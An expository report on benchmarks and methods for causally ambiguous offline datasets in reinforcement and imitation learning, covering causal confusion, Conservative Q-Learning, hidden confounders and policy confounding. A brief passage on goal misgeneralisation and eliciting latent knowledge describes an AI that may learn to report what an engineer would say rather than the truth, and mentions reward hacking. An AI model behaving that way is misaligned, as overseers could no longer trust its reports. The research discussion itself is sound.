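# Benchmarks of causally ambiguous offline datasets for reinforcement learning

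## Offline learning and the problem of misleading features

A causally ambiguous dataset is a fixed record of behaviour in which a feature that matters to the task nearly always occurs together with one that doesn't. Researchers in reinforcement learning and imitation learning build such datasets to find out which of the two features an agent relies on. They train the agent on the record, without letting it act in the world, and then observe its behaviour in situations where the features no longer occur together.

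*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. Two neural networks with the same architecture learn to drive by copying a human driver. Network A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both networks reproduce the recorded actions with few errors, but on the road only B drives well. A has learned to brake only when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking, so it drives worse than B despite having more information. The paper also reports real experiments with this structure.

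### States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the environment is in a state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The environment then returns a number, the reward $r$, and moves to a next state $s'$. For a car, the state includes the positions of other road users, the actions are steering and pedal movements, and the reward might be slightly positive for progress and strongly negative for a collision. The agent often receives only an observation of the state, such as a camera image.

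A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third. The aim is a policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms get there through the Q-value, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define as the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on:

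$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy only has to pick the action with the highest value in each state.

### Two ways to learn from a record

Behavioural cloning, the method in the driving example, is ordinary supervised learning. The network learns to predict the action that the demonstrator took for each observation in the training data, without using rewards. The method's weakness is that the network's mistakes while driving lead to situations that the demonstrator never entered. Levine and colleagues restate a known bound on the number of mistakes. If the cloned policy errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the demonstrator's states, the number of mistakes over $H$ steps can grow as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner could visit states under its own policy and obtain the right action for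 each, the number would grow only as $H\epsilon$.

Offline reinforcement learning also starts from a fixed record, but the record consists of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, and the aim is still the highest return at deployment. The policy that chose the recorded actions, whether human or machine, is the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$. Because the record includes rewards, the learner may be able to outperform the behaviour policy. To do so, it must act differently, which requires estimating the outcomes of actions that the record may not contain.

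It makes these estimates by bootstrapping, that is, by learning from its own current estimates. In Q-learning the training target for $Q(s,a)$ is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action:

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

If nobody in the record ever accelerates towards a pedestrian, the network's value for doing so is pure extrapolation and may be far too high. The maximum selects such overestimates and passes them back to earlier states. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning would try the overrated action, observe the poor result and lower its estimate. An offline learner cannot make this correction because it cannot try the action.

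### Conservative Q-Learning

The algorithm that Kumar and colleagues propose, Conservative Q-Learning or CQL, counters this by making the estimates deliberately pessimistic about actions that the data do not support. It matters here because the main benchmark of causally ambiguous datasets for offline reinforcement learning, which Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) present in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, uses it as the learner. In the form used there, training minimises

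$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-\mathcal{B}Q_{\bar\theta}(s,a)\big)^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_{a}e^{Q_\theta(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big]\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the dataset and $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. The squared term is the ordinary Q-learning loss, which pulls each Q-value towards the bootstrapped target $\mathcal{B}Q_{\bar\theta}$, computed with an older, frozen copy of the weights, $\bar\theta$. The term after $\alpha$ is the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The logarithm in the penalty is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions, so minimising it lowers whichever action values are currently highest. The subtracted part raises the values of actions in the dataset.

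In an invented example, the data for some state contains only braking, and the network gives braking a value of 2 and accelerating a value of 5. The penalty is $\log(e^2+e^5)-2$, or about 3.05. If training lowers the value of accelerating to 1, the penalty falls to about 0.31, and the policy now favors braking. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the method's estimate of the policy's expected value in a state does not exceed the true value. The guarantee does not cover every individual Q-value, and the values of actions that are common in the data may still be too high.

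Gupta and colleagues chose CQL because it is simple, performs competitively, and belongs to a type of algorithm known to cope well with narrow, biased data, which is also the data most likely to mislead a learner about causes. But CQL's pessimism applies to actions, and its objective does not favour the pedestrian over the brake light as the basis for a Q-value. Two Q-functions that agree on every recorded state have the same loss, whichever feature each uses.

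### Features that cause and features that coincide

In the driving example, the pedestrian is a causal feature because it determines which action is right. The brake light is a spurious feature, which correlates with the right action in the recorded data but does not determine it. Causal confusion, which de Haan and colleagues also call causal misidentification, occurs when a learned policy relies on the spurious feature instead of the causal one.

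In reinforcement learning, a misleading feature can coincide with the reward as well as with the action. Gupta and colleagues describe an agent that observes two independent events, X and Y, whenever it receives a reward. The reward depends on Y alone, but the agent may attribute it to X and Y together. If X stops accompanying the reward at deployment, the agent's performance can drop sharply.

Ambiguity is perfect if the features never disagree in the record, and partial if they disagree in a small share of the data. A training example in which they disagree is a disambiguating example. The brake light can produce either kind of ambiguity, depending on timing. If each frame shows the dashboard just before the driver acts, then in the first frame of every stop a pedestrian is ahead, the light is still off and the driver brakes. In the first frame after the stop, the road is clear, the light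 is still on and the driver releases the brake. A forty-frame stop therefore contains two disambiguating examples, one at each end. If the images arrive slightly late, so that the light is already on in every frame labelled "brake", the record contains none.

Even when a dataset contains disambiguating examples, a network may make little use of them for a long time. Training reduces the average error, and a rule that fits nearly all the data removes most of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these rare examples may begin to influence training only once the error on the common ones is close to zero.

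The four combinations of pedestrian and light show where a test has to look:

| Pedestrian ahead | Brake light | Right action | Action of a policy that follows the light | Place in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | Brake | Brake | Common |
| No | Off | Drive on | Drive on | Common |
| Yes | Off | Brake | Drive on | Rare or absent |
| No | On | Drive on | Brake | Rare or absent |

A policy that follows the spurious feature and one that follows the causal feature take the same actions in the upper rows but different actions in the two lower rows, which makes the lower rows distinguishing tests.

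### Why held-out data cannot expose the fault

The usual check on a trained network is to measure its error on data held out from training. This check fails here because the held-out data comes from the same source, so the light and the pedestrian agree in it as often as they do in the training data. Under perfect ambiguity, a policy that follows the light makes no mistakes on the held-out data. If the features disagree in 2% of frames, the same policy still scores 98%.

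A policy that relies on a misleading feature can even score better on held-out demonstrations than one that relies on the true cause. A dashboard light is easier to detect than a pedestrian in a street scene, so a policy that relies on detecting pedestrians but misses 3% of cases would score lower than one that relies on the light. De Haan and colleagues found this pattern in the video game Pong, where the policy with the misleading extra feature had lower error on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward in play.

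The correlation between the brake light and braking breaks down in deployment because the policy's own actions now affect what it observes. The correlation was real in the recorded data, but it held because a human driver pressed the brake and the light then came on. A network that brakes only when the light is on will never brake, since the light stays off until something presses the brake.

Running the agent in the environment is a better check than held-out error, but it is still not sufficient. If rare scenarios are as rare in the test episodes as in the training data, failures on them will barely change the average result. Gupta and colleagues therefore construct test situations with and without the spurious feature in the simple environments where they know what that feature is.

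### Hidden confounders and goal misgeneralisation

The literature often discusses causal confusion together with two neighbouring problems, and the shared vocabulary makes them easy to mix up.

A hidden confounder is a variable that influenced both the recorded actions and the outcomes but is missing from the learner's data. In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) give the example of unrecorded road or weather conditions, which may affect both a driver's decision to brake and the probability of an accident. A learner that compares outcomes with and without braking will then attribute the effects of those conditions to braking. In their survey *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) describe a medical example. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who were already sicker, the drug will look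 less effective than it is.

In the brake light example, the image shows both the light and the pedestrian, and Network A relied on the wrong one. A hidden confounder, by contrast, is missing from the input, so no choice among the visible features can recover it. Kaddour and colleagues make the same distinction for imitation learning. In causal confusion the imitator sees everything the expert saw but does not know which parts mattered, whereas in unobserved confounding the expert may have heard a car horn that the imitator's cameras cannot pick up. More data of the same kind does not remove hidden confounding. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) constructs two models of the world that produce identical data but have different best actions, so the uncertainty remains however large the dataset grows.

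De Haan and colleagues call datasets "confounded" when they have added the agent's previous action to the observation. The added feature is fully visible, and this report's term for such datasets is "causally ambiguous".

Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that coincided with the intended one during training. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Langosco and colleagues (2022) on agents that learn by interaction. Agents trained in mazes where the goal was always in the top-right corner still went to that corner when the goal was elsewhere. The reward was correct throughout, unlike in reward hacking, where a badly specified reward causes the unwanted behaviour. Causal confusion can produce goal misgeneralisation, and in the maze it plausibly did, with position as the spurious feature. But causal confusion concerns the feature a policy relies on, while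 goal misgeneralisation concerns the resulting behaviour. Causal confusion can therefore occur without goal misgeneralisation, as in a car that never brakes and so isn't competently pursuing any goal.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark for causal confusion needs an ambiguous dataset, a control dataset without the ambiguity, a learner, and distinguishing tests.

The ambiguous dataset poses the problem, and its designer has to know which feature is causal, which is spurious and how often they disagree. The control dataset shows whether the ambiguity caused a failure. An agent may do badly in the distinguishing tests simply because the task is hard or the dataset is small, and only a comparison with an agent trained without the ambiguity can rule this out. De Haan and colleagues built a good example of such a pair. Both versions contain the same demonstrations, but only one shows the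 previous action. In their tasks with numerical observations, the control version replaces that action with random noise, so the input stays the same size and loses only the misleading content.

The learner has to be the same on both datasets, including the network architecture and the rule for stopping training. The stopping rule is less obvious in offline reinforcement learning than in behavior cloning. Gupta and colleagues note that performance does not rise steadily during offline training, and that after a certain point the Q-function starts to fit the conservatism penalty to the detriment of the task. They measure reward after every pass through the data and train until it levels off.

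Tests to determine which feature an agent follows should include both cases in which the features disagree, as in the lower rows of the table. A policy that always brakes would pass a test with a pedestrian and no light, but fail one with a clear road and the light on. The tests should also include ordinary situations in which the features agree. An agent that fails those too has not learned the task, so its failures elsewhere are weak evidence of which feature it follows.

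## What an ambiguous dataset can and cannot determine

How much a learner can discover about causes from a fixed dataset depends on whether the features ever disagree in it. A small invented example, similar to but simpler than Gupta and colleagues' Traffic-World dataset, shows this precisely. A car approaches a crossing that has a traffic light and a warning tile in the road, each either on or off. The driver must stop if the light is on and drive on if it is off. The tile does not affect the right action but usually matches the light. The table gives the counts for a dataset of 1,000 approaches by a driver who never makes a mistake, and for a second dataset in which the tile always matches the light.

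| Light | Tile | Right action | Action of a policy that follows the tile | Examples, partial ambiguity | Examples, perfect ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Stop | Stop | 300 | 300 |
| Off | Off | Drive on | Drive on | 680 | 680 |
| On | Off | Stop | Drive on | 10 | 0 |
| Off | On | Drive on | Stop | 10 | 0 |

On the partially ambiguous record, a policy that follows the tile is right in 98% of the 1,000 cases. On a test balanced over the four combinations, it is right 50% of the time and never in the two mismatched combinations. An agent that acts at random also scores 50%, so distinguishing the two requires separate results for each combination.

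### A record without disagreements

With the two small counts at zero, the policy that follows the tile and the policy that follows the light both fit all 980 examples, so no algorithm can separate them from the data alone. If light and tile always match, careful drivers produce the same record in a town where the light determines the right action as in a town where the tile does. An algorithm that receives only this record will therefore behave the same way in both towns. If its policy stops with probability $p$ when the light is on and the tile is off, it is right with probability $p$ in one town and $1-p$ in the other, which averages to 50% for any algorithm. A longer record doesn't help, because the extra examples are also the same in both towns.

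The same argument applies to Q-values. Suppose the right action earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns −1, and the episode ends after one decision, so that each Q-value equals the reward. Even if the record includes some wrong actions, and so covers both stopping and driving on, it determines only four of the eight Q-values. The other four belong to the mismatched combinations and do not appear in the training loss. Bootstrapping does not determine them in longer tasks either, because a combination that never occurs as a next state never enters a training target.

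What fills the gap is the learner's own construction. Write "on" as +1 and "off" as −1, and let a very simple learner estimate the value of stopping as

$$Q(\text{stop})=w_L L+w_T T,\qquad Q(\text{drive on})=-Q(\text{stop}),$$

where $L$ is the light and $T$ the tile. The matched examples require only that $w_L+w_T=1$. When the light is on and the tile off, the value of stopping is $w_L-w_T$, which is 1 if all the weight is on the light and −1 if it is all on the tile. Gradient descent from zero weights divides the weight equally and leaves a tie. If someone now encodes the tile as ±2 instead of ±1, the same procedure ends at $w_L=0.2$ and $w_T=0.4$. The value of stopping becomes $0.2-0.8=-0.6$, and the car drives through the light. The record contains exactly the same information as before.

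When a dataset is perfectly ambiguous, a benchmark measures preferences or knowledge that the learner did not get from the data. The preferences can come from the architecture, the input encoding or the initial weights, and the knowledge from pre-training or a written instruction. These are worth measuring, but a high score is not evidence that the learner inferred the cause from the data. A designer can demonstrate this by keeping the same dataset and reversing the roles of the features in the test. An agent that was right in 90% of the mismatched cases will then be right in 10% of them.

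### A record with a few disagreements

With the 20 mismatched examples, the two towns no longer produce the same record. A policy that follows the tile contradicts 20 recorded actions, and a policy that follows the light contradicts none. The benchmark now measures whether the learner uses this evidence and how fast.

The simple learner does use the mismatched examples, but slowly. With the tile encoded as ±2, gradient descent on all 1,000 examples eventually reaches $w_L=1$ and $w_T=0$, which is correct in every combination. But for small learning steps, the Q-values in the matched combinations come within 5% of their correct values after about a tenth of the training that the agent needs before it first acts correctly in the mismatched ones. Between these two points, the agent is right in 98% of the recorded situations but drives through the light whenever the tile is off. The delay arises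 because only 2% of the examples push the two weights apart, while the rest push them in the same direction. Gupta and colleagues suggest this effect for rare examples, although a deep network need not follow the same timetable. Sampling the four combinations equally often during training would remove the delay, but this is impossible under perfect ambiguity because the dataset contains no mismatched examples.

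A large network may also fit the rare examples by memorising them. If the observations are camera images, it can treat the 20 mismatched pictures as exceptions and still follow the tile in new ones. Zero training error on a partially ambiguous record therefore does not prove that the policy follows the light.

### Observation and intervention

Causal inference has a notation for the difference between the two features. In the record of 1,000 cases, the driver stopped in 300 of the 310 with the tile on, so the observed probability $p(\text{stop}\mid\text{tile on})$ is about 97%. With the tile off, the driver stopped in 10 of 690 cases, or about 1.4%. Switching the tile on at every approach, regardless of the light, is an intervention, written $do(\text{tile on})$. The driver would still follow the light, which is on in 310 of the 1,000 cases, so $p(\text{stop}\mid do(\text{tile on}))$ is 31%.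 The probability would also be 31% if someone switched the tile off at every approach. For the light, the observed and interventional probabilities are the same, because the driver stops whenever it is on, regardless of what turned it on.

If nothing but the light links the tile to the driver's action, an analyst can work out the interventional probability from the record without touching a tile:

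$$p(\text{stop}\mid do(\text{tile on}))=\sum_{L}p(\text{stop}\mid L,\text{tile on})\,p(L)=1\times0.31+0\times0.69.$$

The zero in the last term comes from the ten examples in which the light is off and the tile is on. A perfectly ambiguous dataset has no such examples, so the formula is undefined.

De Haan and colleagues apply this notation to behavioural cloning. In their model, the previous state and action influence every variable in the current state, and an unknown subset of those variables influences the expert's action. They treat any change in which states occur at deployment as an intervention on the state variables $X$. A policy that reproduces $p(A\mid do(X))$, the distribution of the expert's action $A$ under intervention, is therefore robust to such changes.

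The appendix proves that a learner can match these probabilities for every state and action only if it has the right causal graph, meaning the right set of arrows from state variables to the action. In the proof, an intervention cuts the links between the state variables and the past, so a variable is then independent of the action exactly when no arrow leads from it to the action. If two models give the same value for every interventional probability, the same variables are independent of the action in both, so the models have the same arrows.

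The result assumes that the expert's graph has the form just described, that the learner agrees with the expert on all interventional queries, and that the models are faithful. Faithfulness means that every independence in the probabilities follows from the graph, which rules out, for instance, two influences that cancel exactly. The second assumption is stronger than most deployments need, because a policy with a wrong arrow can still drive well if the situations that would expose the error never arise. The theorem also does not give a method for finding the graph from a record.

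### Why standard causal discovery fails

The PC algorithm is the standard example of an algorithm that finds causal graphs in passive data. It tests which variables remain related when others are held fixed, and keeps the graphs that match the results. The test looks simple in de Haan and colleagues' model, where a state variable causes the action if it still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known.

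They tried this test on MountainCar, a control task in which a weak engine has to get a car up a hill, using the version with the previous action added to the observation. They measured mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another:

| Variable | Information about the action | The same, given the previous state and action |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 bits | 0.013 bits |
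| Second cause | 0.707 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Previous action (spurious) | 0.654 bits | 0.027 bits |

In the middle column, the spurious feature's value falls between those of the two causes, so the values don't distinguish it from them. In the last column, all three values are close to zero, so the algorithm would find no cause of the action in the state. The spurious feature's value is the highest of the three.

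The failure comes from determinism. The simulator computes the car's current state exactly from its previous state and action, so the current state adds no information once those are known, even though the expert acts on it. The test therefore finds no dependence despite the causal arrow, which violates faithfulness. De Haan and colleagues point out that this problem is common, because unchanging parts of an image, such as the frame of the car's windscreen, and fixed goals that the agent sees at every step are also deterministic functions of the past. They conclude that a learner needs active interventions in such settings. Their experiment supports this for methods that assume faithfulness, but it does not rule out every use of passive data. In the traffic-light record, for example, comparing the 300 and the 10 examples with the light on is enough to show that the tile makes no difference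 there.

### Ambiguity between goals

In reinforcement learning, the features may also stand for two possible goals. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define this case formally. Their subject is how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, but the definition is general. Let $U$ be the training objective, $\tilde U$ another objective, and $\mathcal S$ the set of conditions under which training takes place. The training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between $U$ and $\tilde U$ if the same policies are optimal for both under every condition in $\mathcal S$:

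$$\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]=\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U]\quad\text{for all }\sigma\in\mathcal S.$$

In the example, $U$ rewards stopping for the light and $\tilde U$ rewards stopping for the tile. If training never includes a mismatch between the light and the tile, the same policies maximise $U$ and $\tilde U$.

The paper's lemma links this ambiguity to goal misgeneralisation. It assumes that the two objectives diverge substantially, meaning that under some other condition every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ does very badly on $U$. It also assumes that the training procedure may output any agent that is optimal under the training conditions. Under these assumptions, the procedure may produce an agent that competently pursues $\tilde U$ in new conditions. The proof takes an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity,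 this agent is also optimal for $U$ throughout training, so the procedure may output it.

Friedl and colleagues call a training procedure indifferent between two agents if, for all its developers know, it could output either. The lemma shows only that such a procedure may output the agent with the wrong goal. It gives no probability for that outcome and does not apply to a procedure with a known preference for the right goal. The simple learner with the tile encoded as ±2 is not indifferent, since it always ends up following the tile, whereas a learner with the opposite encoding would always follow the light. The lemma doesn't predict what a given network will do, so experiments are needed to find out.

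The paper's example is an AI system that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's judgements. Even if every training label is correct, the system may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The definition covers only perfect ambiguity. Twenty mismatches in training are enough to make the sets of optimal policies differ, but a learner that stops training early may still follow the tile. The definition also applies to the environment, not to a finite dataset sampled from it. If mismatches make up 2% of the environment, a random dataset of 100 examples has about a 13% chance of containing none. The learner then faces perfect ambiguity even though the environment is not perfectly ambiguous.

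### How datasets become ambiguous

The most direct way to make a dataset ambiguous is to add a cue. De Haan and colleagues print the previous action as a small number on the screen of a video game, or append it to the sensor readings. The designer then knows which feature is spurious. The dataset is only partly ambiguous, because the expert sometimes changes action, and each change shows that the previous action does not determine the next one.

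Skewed sampling can make a dataset ambiguous without adding a new feature. If light and tile vary independently in a simulator, a designer can still obtain the counts of 300, 680, 10 and 10 by choosing which episodes to keep. The correlation then exists only in the dataset. The designer can set the degree of ambiguity precisely, and can build a control dataset from the same kinds of episode in different proportions.

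A dataset can also become ambiguous unintentionally, because the policy that produced it followed only certain trajectories. An agent that keeps to those trajectories may learn correlations that hold only along them, which Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek call policy confounding in *Bad Habits* (2023). In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) illustrates it with a task called Key2Door, in which a corridor has a key at the left end and a door at the right. The agent observes its location, numbered 0 to 6, and whether it holds the key. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without, and loses 0.01 per step. Training episodes always start at location 2. An efficient agent gets the key before going to the door, so whenever it is at location 3 or beyond, it already has the key. It can then ignore whether it holds the key and rely on its location. If it starts a test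 episode at location 6 without the key, it goes to the door and receives no reward for reaching it.

The definition compares observation with intervention again. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the agent uses, here its location. A policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(do(\Phi(s)),a),$$

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of the next state. The left side is the reward in the states that the policy actually visits. The right side covers every state with the same location, including those that the policy never reaches. At location 6, moving right always earns 1 under the best policy, but after an intervention that places the agent there it earns 1 or 0, depending on the key.

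Suau also calculates how often the agent holds the key at location 6, for policies that choose the best action with different probabilities:

| Probability of the best action | Visits to location 6 with the key |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (random) | 83.2% |
| 0.6 | 93.1% |
| 0.7 | 98.2% |
| 0.8 | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% |

In 1,000 visits, the random policy provides about 168 disambiguating examples, and the policy at 0.8 provides about three. Better policies leave more ambiguous records. This creates a feedback loop for Suau's agents, which learn by interaction, because as an agent improves, it generates fewer examples that could correct its habit. An offline dataset has no such loop, but it keeps the ambiguity of the policy that was recorded. A record of expert behaviour may therefore contain less information about causes than a record of clumsy behaviour, although it contains more about how to do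 the task well.

Suau notes that the problem is worse for on-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's trajectories, than for off-policy methods, which use data from several policies. Offline reinforcement learning counts as off-policy because the learner did not choose the recorded actions. But off-policy methods are less affected because their trajectories vary, and trajectories from a single skilled policy vary little.

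### When the causal feature is missing from the record

Deleting the light from the traffic-light record makes the light a hidden confounder. The learner sees only the tile, which still predicts stopping very well. The mismatched examples no longer help, because without the light they look like driver errors. No policy based on the tile alone can do better than 50% on the balanced test.

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) builds datasets of this kind from existing recordings of simulated robots. One uses Hopper, a one-legged robot whose state is 11 numbers. The recorded agent saw all 11, but the learner does not see the angle of the thigh joint, which influenced both the recorded actions and what happened next.

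An invented one-step example shows why more data cannot resolve the ambiguity. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in some visible state the recorded agent chose action $x$ 80% of the time, earning an average reward of 0.5 when it did. In the other 20% of cases it chose differently, perhaps because of something the learner cannot see, and the dataset does not show what $x$ would have earned. The average reward of always choosing $x$ could be as low as $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0=0.4$ or as high as $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times1=0.6$. A million more examples would give more precise estimates of the 80% and the 0.5, but the range would still be 0.4 to 0.6.

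Juliani and colleagues use the upper end of this range. Their causal Bellman equation extends the same reasoning to many steps. For the share of cases in which the recorded agent acted differently, it assumes the highest possible reward and the best next state. The learning agent then trains online and receives a bonus for moving to states with higher upper bounds. Because online training follows the offline stage, the results do not directly measure purely offline performance.

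With the thigh angle hidden, an agent without the bonus reached an average best return of 1,450, compared with more than 3,000 for an agent with all its sensors. A bonus based on ordinary CQL values gave 1,096, and one based on the upper bounds gave 2,762. Most of the drop from more than 3,000 to 1,450 comes from the missing sensor, since the agent without a bonus used no recorded data. The difference between 1,450 and 1,096 is small given the large variation between the five training runs. Another Hopper variant, with a different reading hidden, isolates the effect of the bonus better. There, the agent scored 3,321 without a bonus and 1,038 with the CQL bonus. The misleading recorded data is a plausible cause, but the main comparison doesn't test the CQL bonus with all sensors available, so a general weakness of that bonus could also contribute.

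Remedies for visible ambiguity, such as collecting mismatched examples or sampling them more often, do not restore a missing variable, and neither does CQL's pessimism. An agent with memory may be able to infer the variable from a sequence of observations, even when a single observation does not reveal it. Recurrent networks provide this memory by carrying information from step to step. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with one body angle hidden, a recurrent agent scored 7,957 and the upper-bound method scored 2,055. But the recurrent agents failed to learn useful policies in several of the more complex tasks.

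Another remedy is an assumption about how the data arose. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a learner without the season in its data may conclude that higher prices increase sales. The price of fuel can serve as an instrumental variable, which affects the action (the ticket price) and affects the outcome (sales) only through that action. Fuel costs change ticket prices for reasons unrelated to holiday demand, so the resulting changes in sales show the effect of price. The method works only if fuel costs affect ticket sales in no other way, which the sales record alone cannot establish.

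## Early datasets for imitation learning and reward learning

Researchers in imitation learning developed a common way of building causally ambiguous datasets, which is to add a misleading cue to a familiar task. Most of the learners in these early studies use behavioural cloning. A related study fits a reward function to comparisons between recorded trajectories. None of these studies trains a policy by offline reinforcement learning, so they provide only indirect evidence about how such policies behave.

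### The previous action as a cue

De Haan and colleagues built their pairs of datasets, with and without the previous action, from five standard tasks. MountainCar and Hopper have numerical observations, while the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown have images. The learner had no information about which number or which part of the image showed the previous action. The previous action predicts the next one well because skilled behaviour is repetitive. In Pong, for example, a player who is moving the paddle up in one frame is usually still moving it up in the next.

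The control version replaced the added reading with noise or left the image unchanged, and both versions used the same network architecture. De Haan and colleagues first trained agents by ordinary reinforcement learning to act as demonstrators, so they could generate as many demonstrations as they needed.

All the cloned policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. When playing, the control policies came closer to the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while the policies with the cue needed many more demonstrations to approach it or never did. In Pong, the cue lowered both the held-out error and the reward.

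The cue stayed visible during these tests but, like the brake light, it now depended on the policy's own actions. The tests measure how much performance drops, and comparison with the control version links the drop to the cue. The mechanism is less certain, and researchers dispute how much of such failures comes from covariate shift, in which a cloned policy drifts into states that the expert never visited.

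### One policy for every candidate graph

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose has two stages. If a state has $n$ variables, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, or 16,384 for the 14 variables of Hopper with the cue. Instead of training a network for each set, they train a single network that also receives a mask $G$, a list of $n$ zeros and ones. Training minimises the average prediction error over random masks:

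$$\mathbb{E}_G\big[\ell\big(f_\phi([X\odot G,\;G]),\,A\big)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the list of state variables, $A$ is the expert's action, $\ell$ is the prediction error and $f_\phi$ is the network. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a zero in the mask $G$ blanks the corresponding variable. After training, each mask gives a different policy. In the driving example, a mask that blanks the brake light gives a policy like Network B's.

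The next stage chooses a mask by intervention, because held-out error does not reliably show which mask is best. In policy execution mode, the algorithm draws a mask, runs the corresponding policy for an episode and records the total reward. A linear regression estimates how much each variable contributes to the reward, and later draws are more likely to pick masks that include the useful variables. Because the regression needs only one weight per variable, the search does not have to try every mask. In expert query mode, the algorithm finds the states where the candidate policies disagree most, collects the expert's actions in those states, and favours the masks whose policies best predict them.

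In MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution identified the true causes within tens of episodes and recovered most of the lost reward. For the Atari games, an autoencoder network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers that ideally represent separate elements of the scene. The method then matched the control version in Pong and UpNDown and improved on the confused policy in Enduro. Expert queries did not help in the Atari games.

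The method depends on the cue having its own variable. When de Haan and colleagues used a random rotation to mix the MountainCar variables, the final reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

This remedy is not purely offline. In the first stage, the network with the mask trains on recorded demonstrations, but choosing a mask in the second stage requires either new episodes with their rewards or an expert who answers new questions. The autoencoder also trains partly on images from random play.

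### Cues in the observation history

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce driving results in which nobody had added a cue. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) used behavioural cloning to train policies for the video game GTA V, one with the car's past positions as input and one without. The policy with this history had lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error on held-out data (0.834 compared with 0.989), but it drove a shorter distance (144.92 compared with 268.95). It also had more collisions on average (6.49 compared with 3.38), although both collision figures varied widely.

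The pattern is the same as in Pong, but the experiment does not identify the misleading feature. Past positions show the car's speed, which a driver needs to know, and also contain traces of the driver's last action.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that cloned policies usually fail because they learn to recover the expert's previous action from consecutive observations and repeat it. They call this the copycat problem, and expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and past actions are easy to recover from the history. In their example, a driver waiting at a red light brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates in every frame. A policy that copies the previous action is wrong only in the frame where the driver switches, but when it controls the car, it never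 starts moving.

The experiments tested this with behavioural cloning on six simulated robots. The observations contained joint positions but no velocities, so a policy needed at least two frames to infer the robot's velocity. The same two frames also reveal the previous action, without any added symbol. The comparison policy saw only one frame, so it could not recover the velocity or the previous action.

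This makes the single-frame policy an imperfect control, because it loses useful information along with the misleading information. The two-frame policy earned more reward in five of the six tasks. In Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, the two-frame policy earned 1,750, the single-frame policy 1,300, and the expert 2,348. The history helped overall, so these rewards alone cannot show whether copying held the two-frame policy back.

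Wen and colleagues measured how much the cloned policy repeated its actions by training a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. In Hopper, the network's mean squared error was 0.0086 on the expert's trajectories and 0.0011 on those of the two-frame cloned policy. The cloned policy's actions were more predictable than the expert's in all six tasks, and its rewards relative to the expert's tended to be lowest where this difference was largest. However, a robot that has fallen over may also act predictably, so some of the repetition could be a result of failure rather than its cause.

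Their remedy provides stronger evidence because it changes what the policy can use. The policy network has an encoder that compresses the history and a second part that chooses the action from the result. A separate adversary network learns to predict the previous action from the compressed history and the current action, while the encoder trains to make this prediction fail. Because the adversary already has the current action, removing information that the two actions share would not make the prediction harder, so the encoder removes only information specific to the previous action.

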